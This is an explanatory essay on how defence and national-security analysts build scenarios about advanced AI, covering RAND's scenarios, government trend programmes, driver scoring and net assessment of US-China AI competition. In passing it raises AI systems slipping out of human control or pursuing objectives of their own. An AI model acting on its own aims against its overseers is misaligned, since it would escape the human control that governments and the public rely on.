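# How defence and national-security analysts build scenarios about advanced AI

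## What a defence AI scenario is and how one gets made

In defence work, a scenario is a coherent account of one possible future that analysts write to test plans, not to predict what will happen. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and security research institutes have used scenarios since the early Cold War, at first for nuclear war and now for artificial intelligence. They usually publish a scenario set, which is several contrasting futures in one study. Analysts place some trust in a policy if it would work in most of those futures.

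RAND, an American research institute with a long history in defence, published a short example in 2023. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2023) sketches four futures that differ in who controls the development of AI. In the first, American companies continue to lead with little regulation. In the second, the US government is alarmed by the pace of development and seizes control, much as it ran the Manhattan Project. In the third, three Chinese organisations announce a breakthrough that the West did not expect. In the fourth, a consortium of governments, companies and universities shares computing power and sets common standards. The paper does not assign probabilities to these futures.

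### Scenario, forecast, plan and wargame

Suppose a European defence ministry relies on an American company's AI model to find weaknesses in the ministry's computer networks. The model is frontier AI, meaning it is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time. The ministry worries about losing access to the model.

A forecast would give that a probability, such as a 15 per cent chance that Washington bars foreign militaries from using such models before 2030. In 2030, anyone could check whether it had happened.

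A scenario would describe how a defence ministry loses its AI supplier and what happens as a result. For example, in 2028 a hostile intelligence service steals a model, Congress reacts, and the supplier gets thirty days to end its foreign defence contracts. The ministry then discovers that it has let go the people who used to do the work by hand. Knowing what to do when the thirty days end matters more to the ministry than whether the scenario has a 2 or 20 per cent chance of happening.

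A plan commits people and money. The ministry will train forty specialists and keep a second, weaker model on its own machines.

In a wargame, the scenario is only the starting position, and the players can change what happens next. Officials play the ministry, the company, Washington and the hostile service, and if the ministry's players find something to offer Washington, the ban may never come. The British military's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, in *8 facts to level up your knowledge on wargames* (2024), defines wargames by how events affect the players' decisions and those decisions affect events. Under NATO's wargaming handbook, a wargame also needs friction, which the game's rules supply, and feedback.

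Not everyone distinguishes forecasts from scenarios this sharply. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a survey of the field, counts forecasts with varied assumptions as scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way. The narrower usage, which excludes these forecasts, suits defence better. A forecasting model can produce high, medium and low versions of a trend, but according to the UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), all of them rest on one fixed view of how the system works, and that view becomes less reliable the further ahead one looks. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, an account of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are right often enough for managers to rely on them, and then fail to predict the large shifts for which managers need them most.

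Scenarios can be exploratory, describing what could happen, or normative, starting from a future that somebody wants or fears and working out how the world might reach or avoid it. Many sets include both kinds without labelling them. RAND's consortium future, for example, ends with a healthy AI sector and trustworthy systems, and reads like a hoped-for future placed among exploratory scenarios. Shell's planners tried to avoid this mixing. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of the company's scenario work, explains that readers learn nothing from an ideal future and nobody wants to explore a terrible one.

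### Why leave out the probability?

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes a distinction that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann drew at RAND in 1957, between statistical uncertainty and what they called real uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random variation, and analysts can calculate it. Real uncertainty comes from differences in what people assume and value, and Kahn and Mann thought it could not be calculated. For example, analysts can estimate the error rate of a drone's target-recognition software by running enough trials. They can't use the same method to estimate whether a frightened government would nationalise its AI companies, because there is no long run of similar cases to count and the answer depends on the aims of officials who may not yet be in office.

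Analysts can ask people for a numerical estimate, but it can be hard to justify when a minister asks where it came from. A scenario avoids that question, but somebody still has to pick four futures out of hundreds, which means judging which ones deserve attention. Kahn and Wiener (1967) more or less conceded this in *The Use of Scenarios*, where they wrote that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they focus on and may do little or nothing for the rest.

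In the RAND lecture *Political-Military Scenarios*, DeWeerd (1967) also defended scenarios by arguing that the credible parts of a well-made scenario make up for a weak one, whereas one mistake ruins a prediction of a single event. This holds only if nobody treats the scenario as a prediction. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true but more convincing, so an analyst who forgets the scenario's purpose can be badly misled.

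### From RAND to Shell and back

The word "scenario" came from film and radio. DeWeerd remembered that in the summer of 1944 he heard an American general ask for the "scenario" of a recent military event and assumed the general was joking. By the late 1950s, analysts at RAND were writing scenarios to give future weapons and strategies a plausible setting, which the mathematical methods of the day did not supply. According to Fosbrook, Kahn wanted a scenario to show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

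Early war-game scenarios often answered neither. DeWeerd recalled that while the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, an opening scenario might state merely that the Soviet Union had launched a surprise atomic attack, or the reverse, without giving reasons. Once the Soviet Union could do serious damage in return, planners had to think about limited wars. Scenarios grew because they had to explain what kept these wars limited, such as alliance obligations, rights to fly over other countries, and the losses each side would accept. In one game DeWeerd saw that had no opening scenario, the player representing Britain responded to a Soviet threat by moving the British army to Colorado.

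Kahn left RAND in 1961 and helped found the Hudson Institute, which took scenarios to civilian government and then to business. Pierre Wack, at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's approach and tried it on two local questions: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market. Combining the two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios, arranged in a square. Wack's diagram is dated 1970, but the practitioners' handbook *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* dates the exercise to 1968.

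This was Shell's first two-axis matrix, and Wack was not impressed with it. Combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies, and did not help managers decide. Shell's top management was equally unimpressed by a later set of four global scenarios. Wack's team then studied the main actors one at a time. They worked out that Iran's oil reserves would soon shrink relative to its production, so Iran would stop pushing for higher volume and start pushing for higher prices. This reasoning ruled out some futures, which the matrix had not done.

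Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, say the matrix was never core to the company's practice. Peter Schwartz, who ran the Shell team in the early 1980s, made it famous by later promoting it at a consultancy, Global Business Network. The Government Office for Science now teaches it to British officials as the main way to build scenarios.

### The working terms, and where AI stands now

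A driver is a force that analysts expect to shape the future. For the ministry with the borrowed model, drivers include the price of computing power, the pace at which models improve and relations within the alliance. Some important drivers are close to settled. Wack gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which is sure to raise the river in towns downstream within days. Other drivers matter just as much but could go either way. Analysts call these critical uncertainties, and one example is whether Washington will keep sharing its best models with allies.

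An axis is a critical uncertainty drawn as a line between contrasting outcomes, such as free sharing at one end and strict national control at the other. Scenarios differ in where they fall on that line. The end state is the condition of the world at the close of a scenario. A signpost is an observable event or measure, such as a new clause in American export licences, that shows which scenario is becoming more likely.

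Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Studies differ on the exact test, so two sets of scenarios that both "reach AGI in 2030" may describe quite different systems. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which has run hundreds of simulations for officials, executives and academics, focuses on AGI's consequences rather than its definition. This avoids a lot of arguing, but it may also let people agree on a policy while picturing different systems.

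Kahn and Wiener insisted that any scenario has to start from some reasonable version of the present, and with AI, a description of the present soon goes out of date. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best model with downloadable weights, a Chinese one, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

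The experts consulted for the 2023 RAND study by Pavel and colleagues agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. They may still be right, since following three months behind is not the same as leading. But the study's "Chinese Surprise" scenario depends on Western policymakers having consistently played down Chinese progress, and an analyst starting today would have to explain how they could still be doing so.

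### The stages of construction

In rough order, an analyst building a full set does the following.

1. Fix the question: which decision the set should inform, and how far ahead it should look. The Government Office for Science advises at least five years and generally ten to twenty. Pavel and colleagues wrote about the near term.
2. Collect drivers, often from government trend reports.
3. Compare the competitors through net assessment, a long-range study of how two rivals' strengths, weaknesses and habits interact.
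4. Gather expert judgement in interviews, in workshops or from a Delphi panel, whose members answer anonymously over several rounds.
5. Sort the drivers by importance and uncertainty, and choose the axes.
6. Write the path between today and each end state. DeWeerd's rule still serves here: nothing in the future may differ from the present unless the scenario explains what changed it.
7. Check the assumptions underneath the story and set signposts.
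8. Hand the set to a red cell, a team with the job of attacking accepted assumptions or reasoning as an adversary would.
9. Play one or more of the scenarios as a game.
10. Test policies against the whole set, and ask afterwards whether it changed any decision.

An analyst can skip stages or change their order, and this affects what participants get to decide. In the British toolkit, workshop participants choose the axes. Pavel and colleagues presented experts with four scenarios as a baseline to criticise. Experts in that position can say a good deal about the scenarios, but someone else has already chosen how they differ.

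How analysts divide the possible futures is one of the two choices that most shape a scenario set. RAND divided its four scenarios by who controls AI, which highlights rivalry and regulation. None of the four depicts a stall in technical progress or AI systems slipping out of human control, although the same study warns that AI could become a geopolitical actor with its own objectives. That warning appears among the findings, so a ministry that tested its policy only against the four scenarios would miss it.

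The other choice is who takes part. The Government Office for Science sets a minimum of eight to twelve people for building scenarios and prefers larger, more diverse groups. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* recommends participants who will speak their minds and can leave disagreements unresolved, and leaders who can stay for the whole exercise. In defence, the customer usually influences the scenario too, even when absent. DeWeerd (1973), in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, complained that defence researchers had mostly written scenarios for a crisis or war that the user had already picked. The earlier lecture described the worse habit of writing a scenario to make a particular weapon look good. For example, a ministry that has just bought drone swarms can easily commission a scenario in which swarms decide the war.

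The people in the room also decide what counts as plausible. In 1940 an American officer, Matthew Ridgway, wrote the opening of a war game in which Japan started a war with a surprise air attack on the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. According to DeWeerd, fellow officers objected that this was too improbable to base a manoeuvre on. The attack came a year later. One case proves little, since nobody counts the wild scenarios that officers were right to reject. But the officers could rely only on their own judgment of what Japan would do, and a group that judged differently might have played the game.

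## Choosing the drivers: government trend programmes

To get from a broad question to a short list of drivers, an analyst scans for signs of change, groups them, and ranks the groups by how much they matter and how uncertain they are. Many teams skip some of this work by starting from a list that a government has published. The best-known lists come from the British defence ministry, the American intelligence agencies and NATO. These lists are very broad and each has hundreds of contributors, but AI has entered them slowly.

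### From signs of change to a list

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs that something is changing. Suppose the European ministry with the borrowed American model wants to keep checking its networks for weaknesses until 2035. Its analysts might notice a new clause in an export licence, a free model that does the job nearly as well, or several resignations among the ministry's own specialists. They would then write a few lines on each, giving the date, the source and what it could change.

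The British do this on a much larger scale. The futures team for the sixth edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, published in 2018, started in early 2016 by looking for gaps in earlier editions. The team surveyed people online and identified the topics with the most publications since the previous edition. A workshop then chose 39 topics, and the team later added three more. Each topic went to one researcher, who usually commissioned at least one academic paper.

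Forty-two topics are too many to rank, so the analyst has to group them. The British team reduced theirs to six drivers. The grouping affects every later step. The seventh edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) puts AI in a single driver with sensors, data storage, processing power and connectivity. Connectivity has grown fairly steadily for decades, while AI might advance suddenly or stall. Anyone who scores that driver as a whole will probably rate it important and fairly predictable, because the grouping has already hidden its most uncertain part, AI.

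The wording of a trend also matters. One of the 22 trends in the 2024 edition is that societies and economies will become increasingly automated and dependent on AI. This allows only one outcome, so the European ministry would have to turn it back into an open question, such as whose AI the ministry will depend on, to build contrasting scenarios.

### Scoring five drivers

Suppose ten officials at the ministry score five drivers from 1 to 5, once for impact and once for uncertainty. All the numbers below are invented.

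| Driver | Average impact | Lowest and highest impact score | Average uncertainty | Impact × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Washington shares its best models with allies | 4.8 | 4–5 | 4.5 | 21.6 |
| Whether AI takes over most AI research | 3.2 | 1–5 | 4.6 | 14.7 |
| How close free, downloadable models come to the best closed ones | 3.9 | 3–5 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| How much the armed forces depend on AI software | 4.8 | 4–5 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
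| The price of computing power | 3.0 | 2–4 | 2.4 | 7.2 |

Washington's willingness to share scores highest, which makes it an obvious candidate for an axis. The bottom two drivers tie at 7.2, but the ministry should treat them differently. The officials are nearly certain that the armed forces will depend heavily on AI, and they think it matters a great deal, so it belongs in the background of every scenario, like Wack's monsoon rain. The price of computing power matters less, and the ministry can mention it briefly. Multiplying the two scores hides this difference, so it is better to plot impact against uncertainty on a chart.

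The driver about AI research has a different problem. Five officials gave it a 5 for impact and the other five gave it a 1 or a 2, so the average of 3.2 reflects no one's view. A team that kept only the drivers with an average impact above 3.5 would drop it. The low scorers may doubt that it will happen by 2035, in which case they have recorded that doubt in the wrong column. The chair can check by asking everyone to assume that it does happen and score the impact again. If the officials are still split, they disagree about the consequences, and that disagreement probably deserves a scenario. The UK Ministry of Defence showed splits like this in its 2018 chart of impact and uncertainty, with larger markers where assessments varied more.

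These scores also don't measure how the drivers affect one another. To correct for that, analysts can use cross-impact analysis, in which they take the drivers in pairs and ask how much a change in one would change the other. The UK Ministry of Defence did this for all 22 of its 2024 trends, which makes 231 pairs, and found that almost all of them were connected. In the invented example, AI that does its own research could widen the gap between closed and downloadable models and make Washington less willing to share. A driver that half the officials scored 1 or 2 would then affect two of the others.

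### Where AI appears in the official lists

The fifth edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global strategic trends* (2014) has no separate section on technology, because the analysts thought it was part of every other subject. The ministry's announcement, *MOD identifies future strategic trends*, included automation among the themes but not AI.

By 2018 AI appeared in the British list in three ways. It was one of many technologies that growing computing power would improve. "Harnessing artificial intelligence" was also one of sixteen focus areas in which the ministry saw great potential for profound change, and it thought AI might challenge ideas about work and even human purpose. Finally, the ministry used the spread of AI as an example of a discontinuity, something that redirects or ends a trend.

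The 2024 edition was the first after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the section on AI, the UK Ministry of Defence named ChatGPT and Google's Bard as language applications that would help people retrieve data, write reports and communicate across languages. The section does not mention AGI, and the closest it comes is AI that can write its own code or develop itself. The ministry's first example of what such a system might do was to revolutionise computer games. It thought this kind of AI plausible "in the longer term", and two years later AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

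The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the American intelligence agencies, addressed general-purpose AI sooner. Its 2021 report, *Global Trends 2040*, treats technology as one of four structural forces, alongside demographics, the environment and economics. Within technology, it gives special attention to AI, biotechnology, and new materials and manufacturing. The report defines AGI as a future system that may match or exceed a human's capacity to understand and learn. A chart of machine intelligence runs from antilock brakes and spam filters up to AGI, with a note that AGI's emergence and capability are unclear.

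The council said no more about AGI. It went on to discuss consequences for jobs, data, privacy, ethics and warfare, all of which much narrower systems could bring about. A reader would learn that AGI was possible but not how to work out what it might do to an alliance or to nuclear deterrence. In their sections on AI, neither the council nor the British ministry considered systems with aims of their own, which the RAND study by Pavel and colleagues at least raised as a warning.

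NATO's list comes from Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that prepares the alliance for future wars. The command published its Strategic Foresight Analysis series between 2013 and 2017 and restructured the process in 2022, according to its *Charting NATO's Strategic Course* (2023). The next full edition, *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024), extends to 2043. Its analysts identified seven drivers and wrote four scenarios, according to *Strategic Foresight in NATO and Strategic Commands*.

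By the end of 2023, AI was appearing in the headings of NATO's trend publications. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis Topics* (2023) included a December article called "The Age of Artificial Intelligence", though its subtitle was about emerging technologies converging. In 2025, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* listed the "Race for AI and Quantum Superiority" as one of six trends. Calling it a race directs attention to who is ahead, and an analyst who copies that heading into a list of drivers may never ask what happens if the winner cannot control the technology.

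### Why AI comes in late

Some of the delay comes from how long the reports take to produce. The 2018 British edition took more than two and a half years. The team was already interviewing people online for its successor during the Covid lockdowns, so part of the research predates ChatGPT. This timetable suits the governments that use the reports. British governments hold strategic reviews every four to five years, according to the Pacific Forum's *Navigating a more dangerous and uncertain future*, and the National Intelligence Council timed Global Trends for the start of each presidential term. AI models, however, now change several times a year.

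The programmes' rules about evidence also cause delay. To keep its work objective, the British team relies on trends that researchers can already document, and a capability that is only a few months old has no such trend. Counting publications has a similar effect because it favours subjects that academics have had time to write about. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged part of the problem in 2018, after readers complained that its trends gave too linear a view of the future.

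Even well-documented trends can mislead. In the same edition, the ministry wrote that China's economy could overtake America's at market values by 2020, but that year it was still much smaller.

As a remedy, the UK Ministry of Defence added four "future worlds", which differ in how widely power is spread and how far states and other actors cooperate. This makes the trends less fixed, but AI can affect these worlds only by shifting power or changing how far actors cooperate. For 2024 the ministry added five pathways into the future. These depend on factors such as climate disruption, the war in Ukraine, Chinese influence and failing governments, but none depends on how capable AI becomes.

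The number of people who have to agree also affects which drivers are chosen. The Voroscope's *NATO's Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024), written by a futurist who contributed to the analysis, reports that some 800 people took part in workshops for it. NATO Allied Command Transformation needs that many because the allies have different ideas about the future, and the analysis is meant to give them a shared baseline. A claim that half the participants find absurd probably won't survive. That is often good because it keeps out fads, but it also keeps out drivers like the one in the invented table that divided the officials evenly.

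Some people inside these programmes know this. At NATO's foresight conference in Rome in October 2025, the Italian foresight specialist Gabriele Rizzo argued that organisations reject unfamiliar futures and should rehearse "preposterous" ones. Rizzo's examples, reported in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *2025 Allied Foresight Conference*, were abundant energy from nuclear fusion, factories in space, and infrastructure that is living and programmable. None was about AI, perhaps because it already seemed too familiar.

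### What the long lists are good for

Analysts in government trend programmes study ageing, migration, debt, energy and climate as closely as technology, and they trace how each affects the others. This breadth is useful to AI specialists, who usually list chips, algorithms, talent and regulation as drivers and assume the rest of the world will stay roughly the same.

Several of these links directly affect the European ministry. The UK Ministry of Defence expects Europe's workforce to shrink, so the forty backup specialists will be harder to recruit and keep, and the ministry will be tempted to automate more of their work. That would make it more dependent on the model whose loss it is trying to guard against. Building a national model would be another option, but ageing populations are expensive and many European governments are already deep in debt. Digital technology and the shift to clean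 energy both need minerals that China largely controls, so a crisis over Taiwan could disrupt the ministry's hardware and electricity supplies at once. Few of these connections would come up in a workshop of machine-learning researchers.

The people who write the three lists talk to each other a great deal, so a driver's appearance on all of them is weaker evidence of its importance than it would be if they worked separately. NATO worked with the British team, whose staff included officers and officials from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden. The head of the American group that wrote Global Trends gave the opening address at the final workshop for NATO Allied Command Transformation's 2023 analysis, and based it on the 2040 edition. If all three programmes play down a driver, they may well have picked up the same blind spot from one another.

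So a team does best to take its slow-changing drivers from the official lists and update the AI drivers itself, every few months if it can. The British government has partly done this outside its defence programme, in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*. The report describes five futures that are only about AI, ranging from a "slow burn" to a "take-off". The government hopes all departments will use them as a common starting point, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

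### The end of Global Trends

On 20 August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees America's 18 intelligence organisations, announced that it would shrink by more than 40 per cent (ODNI, 2025). It also closed the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote Global Trends, and dropped the edition the group had drafted for 2025. The Pentagon had shut its Office of Net Assessment earlier that year.

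ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives the official explanation for the changes. It says that staff of the director, Tulsi Gabbard, reviewed the draft and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to push a political agenda that ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities. Gabbard also told employees in a letter that the group had been a hub for "injecting partisan priorities", as Axios reported in *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*.

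Critics thought climate change was the real reason for eliminating the report. Former officials told the *New York Times* that the draft's climate warnings interfered with the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that Global Trends had ever had a political agenda and said the country might now be unprepared for threats such as climate change.

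Bad analysis would be a good reason to reject a draft, but disagreement with the president's priorities would not, because a study that looks twenty years ahead should raise issues that current policy neglects. ODNI's fact sheet quoted nothing from the draft, so outsiders cannot tell from it how bad the analysis was. Whatever the draft's quality, government analysts who choose drivers now know that they can lose the whole programme over an unwelcome one.

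When ODNI cut back its centres for cyber threats, weapons proliferation and foreign influence, it named other offices that already did the same work, but it named none for Global Trends. Restarting Global Trends would take a new team and months of work. The last edition before the closure was published in 2021, and AGI appears in it as a label at the top of a chart.

American teams can still find newer lists of drivers outside government. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, publishes a yearly assessment of the forces that will shape the coming decade, most recently *Global Foresight 2036* (2026). Global Trends came out every four years, but it reached each new administration while it was writing its national security strategy, and no think tank has a guaranteed place in that process.

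## Comparing the competitors: net assessment

Defence analysts use net assessment, the long-range comparison of two rivals, to study how each will respond to the other, which a list of drivers leaves out. An analyst who lists computing power as a driver, for example, still has to work out what China does when Washington restricts its supply of chips, and what Washington does next. Andrew Marshall developed net assessment and ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015.

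The "net" in net assessment means the same as in net profit, according to *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006), a guide for American officers by a Yale professor who had worked with the method for years. Just as an accountant subtracts costs from revenue, a net assessor sets the opponent's actions against those of their own side. Large governments find this hard because the military knows its own plans, the intelligence agencies know the opponent's, and both guard their secrets. In the 1950s, RAND analysts badly overestimated Soviet nuclear striking power because nobody had told them that the engines of the Bison and Bear bombers tended to fail on the way across the Arctic.

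### How a net assessor works

Analysts first choose which competition to assess. Bracken's cautionary example is General Motors, which in the 1970s focused on Ford and Chrysler. GM understood these rivals well because all three companies used the same technology, hired from the same labour markets and bought the same steel. Toyota and Nissan, which managed stock and production quite differently, then took market share from the American companies for thirty years.

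The choice can also reveal a question that everyone has neglected. Herman Kahn once told a Pentagon audience that the Hudson Institute had the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When an official objected, Kahn replied that two junior people had spent a couple of days on the subject, more than the whole Department of Defense had.

Analysts then examine trends over a much longer period than a news cycle or a presidential term. China's forces change little from one year to the next, but Bracken pointed out in 2006 that the number of missiles facing Taiwan had grown from almost none to more than 800 in twenty years. Beliefs about power usually change later than power itself. In October 1941 the journalist John Gunther wrote that everyone knew Britain was the strongest military power in Asia, but within months it was a distant third.

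The assessor then looks for asymmetries, or differences in how the two sides compete. Many of these come from the way each side's organisations behave. Soviet design bureaus with political influence or famous engineers got more than their share of the defence budget, regardless of military need. An analyst who assumed that every Soviet weapon answered an American weakness would often have mistaken the results of internal politics for a careful plan.

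Net assessment differs from counting forces, though the counts still matter. A Department of Defense (1974) memo reviewed a comparison of the American and Soviet navies and agreed with its message, but found its measures "still rather crude" and easy to attack. The memo also questioned how the comparison described each navy's missions. Missions matter because a navy built to keep sea lanes open needs different ships from one built to close them, so a table of ships alone can't show who is ahead.

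A net assessor diagnoses the competition and usually leaves the choice of strategy to policymakers. This suits scenario work, because an analyst who has already settled on a policy will be tempted to write futures in which it succeeds.

### America and China in AI

The European ministry with the borrowed American model could start by asking which competition affects it. The ministry depends more on the contest over whose AI other countries will use than on the contest to build the best model, which gets the most attention. Its analysts could then go through the usual headings and ask a different question under each.

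| | What a ranking usually counts | What a net assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Installed chips | Who can cut off whose supply, and how long would a replacement take? |
| Talent | Leading researchers working in each country | How many would leave if visa rules or politics changed? |
| Models | Test scores | Who can keep using a model if its maker or its maker's government objects? |
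| Adoption | Share of companies using AI | Does using AI help a country improve its next models? |
| Energy | Electricity generated | How quickly can each side power a new data centre? |
| State and companies | Public spending | Which companies can refuse their government, and who decides which of them get scarce chips? |
| Aims | Usually nothing | What does each government want AI for? |

A ranking table hides how the answers affect one another. American companies design the best AI chips, and Washington has restricted sales of advanced ones to China since 2022. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where new data centres can wait years for a grid connection. If a hypothetical ranking gave America 9 out of 10 for chips and 4 for electricity, and gave China the reverse, both countries would total 13 and the table would show a tie.

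A data centre needs both chips and electricity, so the lower of the two scores is a better guide to how much AI each country can run. The lower score is 4 for both countries, still a tie. But if Washington lifted its restrictions and China's chip score rose to 8, China's usable computing power would double about as fast as suppliers could deliver the chips. No foreign government could do the same for America's electricity, although Beijing's hold on critical minerals gives it influence elsewhere in the supply chain. Building more capacity would be slow for both countries. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), gives ranges of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

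Rankings of models also leave out whether access can be withdrawn. China's best downloadable model ranks behind the best closed American ones, but the important difference for the ministry is that Washington can end its access to a closed American model, while nobody can take back a model it has already downloaded. The ministry would still have other worries about a Chinese model, such as hidden flaws and an angry ally.

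This diagnosis rules out some futures, or at least makes them harder to write. A scenario writer who has China serving AI to half the world from its own data centres must explain where the chips came from. The diagnosis also suggests how the actors would behave, much as Wack's study of Iran did for Shell. And it reveals open questions that a ranking would miss, such as whether Beijing will keep letting Chinese companies give away their best models. An analyst with only a ranking will probably pick "which state leads" as an axis.

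The row on aims could change the whole comparison, because analysts disagree about whether Beijing is racing to build AGI. If it mainly wants AI in factories and government offices, frontier test scores don't measure how well it is meeting its aims.

### Scorecards and net assessments

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, published a method for comparing countries in May 2026. Using the method in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analyst selects the outcomes that matter, finds indicators for them, analyses the data, and then develops policy options. The method sorts the relevant factors into four pillars: science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. In GAO's example, policymakers want to help American companies export AI, so the analyst ranks the United States and its peers on outcomes such as influence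 over global technical standards.

GAO's four steps produce a scorecard. The method is sensible because the analyst has to define "competitive" before collecting any data, and it can also be used to follow one country over time. But none of the steps covers how a rival would respond to the policy options. If America subsidised its AI exports and China responded by cutting its prices, the ranking would show the effect only a year or two later.

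The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington group founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has also published scorecards. In its gap analyses, SCSP judges whether America or China leads in each technology separately. This helps officials decide which technology needs money, but it is less useful for working out whether a lead in batteries makes up for a shortage of chips.

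*National Power After AI* (2021) comes much closer to Marshall's method. This paper from CSET, a centre for security and technology at Georgetown University, drew directly on the Office of Net Assessment's 2016 summer study of AI. It criticises analysts who assume that AI makes each country's aircraft and businesses, say, 10 per cent faster and stronger, so that whoever adopts it first and most widely wins. It compares a major innovation to a change in the natural environment, which can turn a handicap into a useful trait or vice versa. Railways, for example, made countries rich in the materials for steel more powerful.

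CSET applied this to China by suggesting that algorithms that need a lot of data may favour authoritarian states, which already collect it on their own people. The example illustrates the method, but its conclusion could become outdated because it depends on which kind of AI matters most. Records of where citizens go and what they buy may be less useful for training an AI agent to write software than for training a surveillance system. CSET called the paper a first step. It is best read as a framework for a net assessment, since it offers a way to find asymmetries but does not fully describe how the two countries' organisations behave.

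### When does a lead last?

In RAND's contribution, Sytsma uses a mathematical model to examine when an early lead in AGI fades and when it turns into a "decisive economic advantage", in which the leader's gains feed further gains until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

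The simplest version assumes plentiful hardware and investment that adjusts quickly. Let *q* be the gap in quality and *d* the gap in deployment, with zero meaning that the blocs are level. Once the leader's head start is over, the gaps change each year like this:

change in *q* = *aq* + *βd*

change in *d* = *ρq* + *bd*

The numbers *a* and *b* describe how each gap changes on its own. They are normally negative, because knowledge spreads and followers copy. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. The number *β* measures how much wider deployment improves the leader's AI, for instance by generating data, and *ρ* measures how much better AI leads to wider deployment. When *a* and *b* are both negative, the blocs converge if *ab* is greater than *βρ*, which means that copying closes the gaps faster than the loop between use and improvement widens them.

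In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *a* and *b* are both −0.2, and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. The leader pulls away because the product of *β* and *ρ* (0.81) is larger than the product of *a* and *b* (0.04). This happens even though the leader's AI never improves itself and each gap would shrink if left alone.

Scarce hardware changes the condition, because the leader can only learn from the AI it has the chips to run. The gap now closes if *βμ* is less than *a*(*c* + *μ*), where *c* describes how the hardware gap changes on its own and *μ* measures how much of its extra income the leader puts into hardware. Sytsma's "stable gap" illustration sets *a* and *c* at −0.15, *β* at 0.2 and *μ* at 0.05. The left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap slowly closes. With *μ* at 0.1, the left side is 0.020 and the right side is 0.0075, so the gap widens. The gap stops closing when *μ*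 reaches about 0.064, which on Sytsma's scale means spending roughly 6.4 per cent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. In late 2025 the world was spending about 0.4 per cent of its GDP on cloud infrastructure. So a chip shortage can hold back a leader for a while, and then protect its lead once it can afford to build more than anyone else.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying inputs. About a fifth converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years.

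Most of the divergence comes from the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so these shares are not odds. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five of every eight draws. A positive *a* means that better AI by itself speeds up further improvement, and given the ranges for the other numbers, it always leads to divergence. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, all but 82 had a positive *a*. Sytsma set the upper end of the range partly by assuming that a quarter of any speed-up in software progress would stay with the leader. The conditions for convergence are more useful to an analyst than the percentages because they show what to measure.

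Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases where AI did not speed up its own improvement, but in under 12 per cent of cases where it did. A strong effort to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented the gap in 19 per cent and under 1 per cent of those cases, respectively. The 93 per cent figure is based on only about 80 runs. It also doesn't show whether American export controls would work, because in the simulations the bloc that is behind imposes the restrictions, and in 2026 America is ahead.

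Unlike a scorecard, the model captures interaction and long periods. But it is not a net assessment, because the two blocs follow identical rules apart from the head start. It therefore leaves out other differences between China and the United States, as well as institutional mistakes, such as a ministry giving its chips to the wrong laboratory. Bracken reported that game theory and other formal approaches had never proved very useful in net assessment, for roughly this reason. An assessor could still use Sytsma's conditions to ask which of the two countries learns more from the AI it deploys.

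### What a two-sided comparison leaves out

The Department of Defense's description of the job covered America's military capabilities "in comparison with those of other countries or groups of countries". Companies do not fit that description, although they own the strongest models and decide who gets them. Third countries can fit, but usually as members of one side. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. In a two-column table, both end up as American assets, though neither the Taiwanese nor the Dutch government would describe itself that way.

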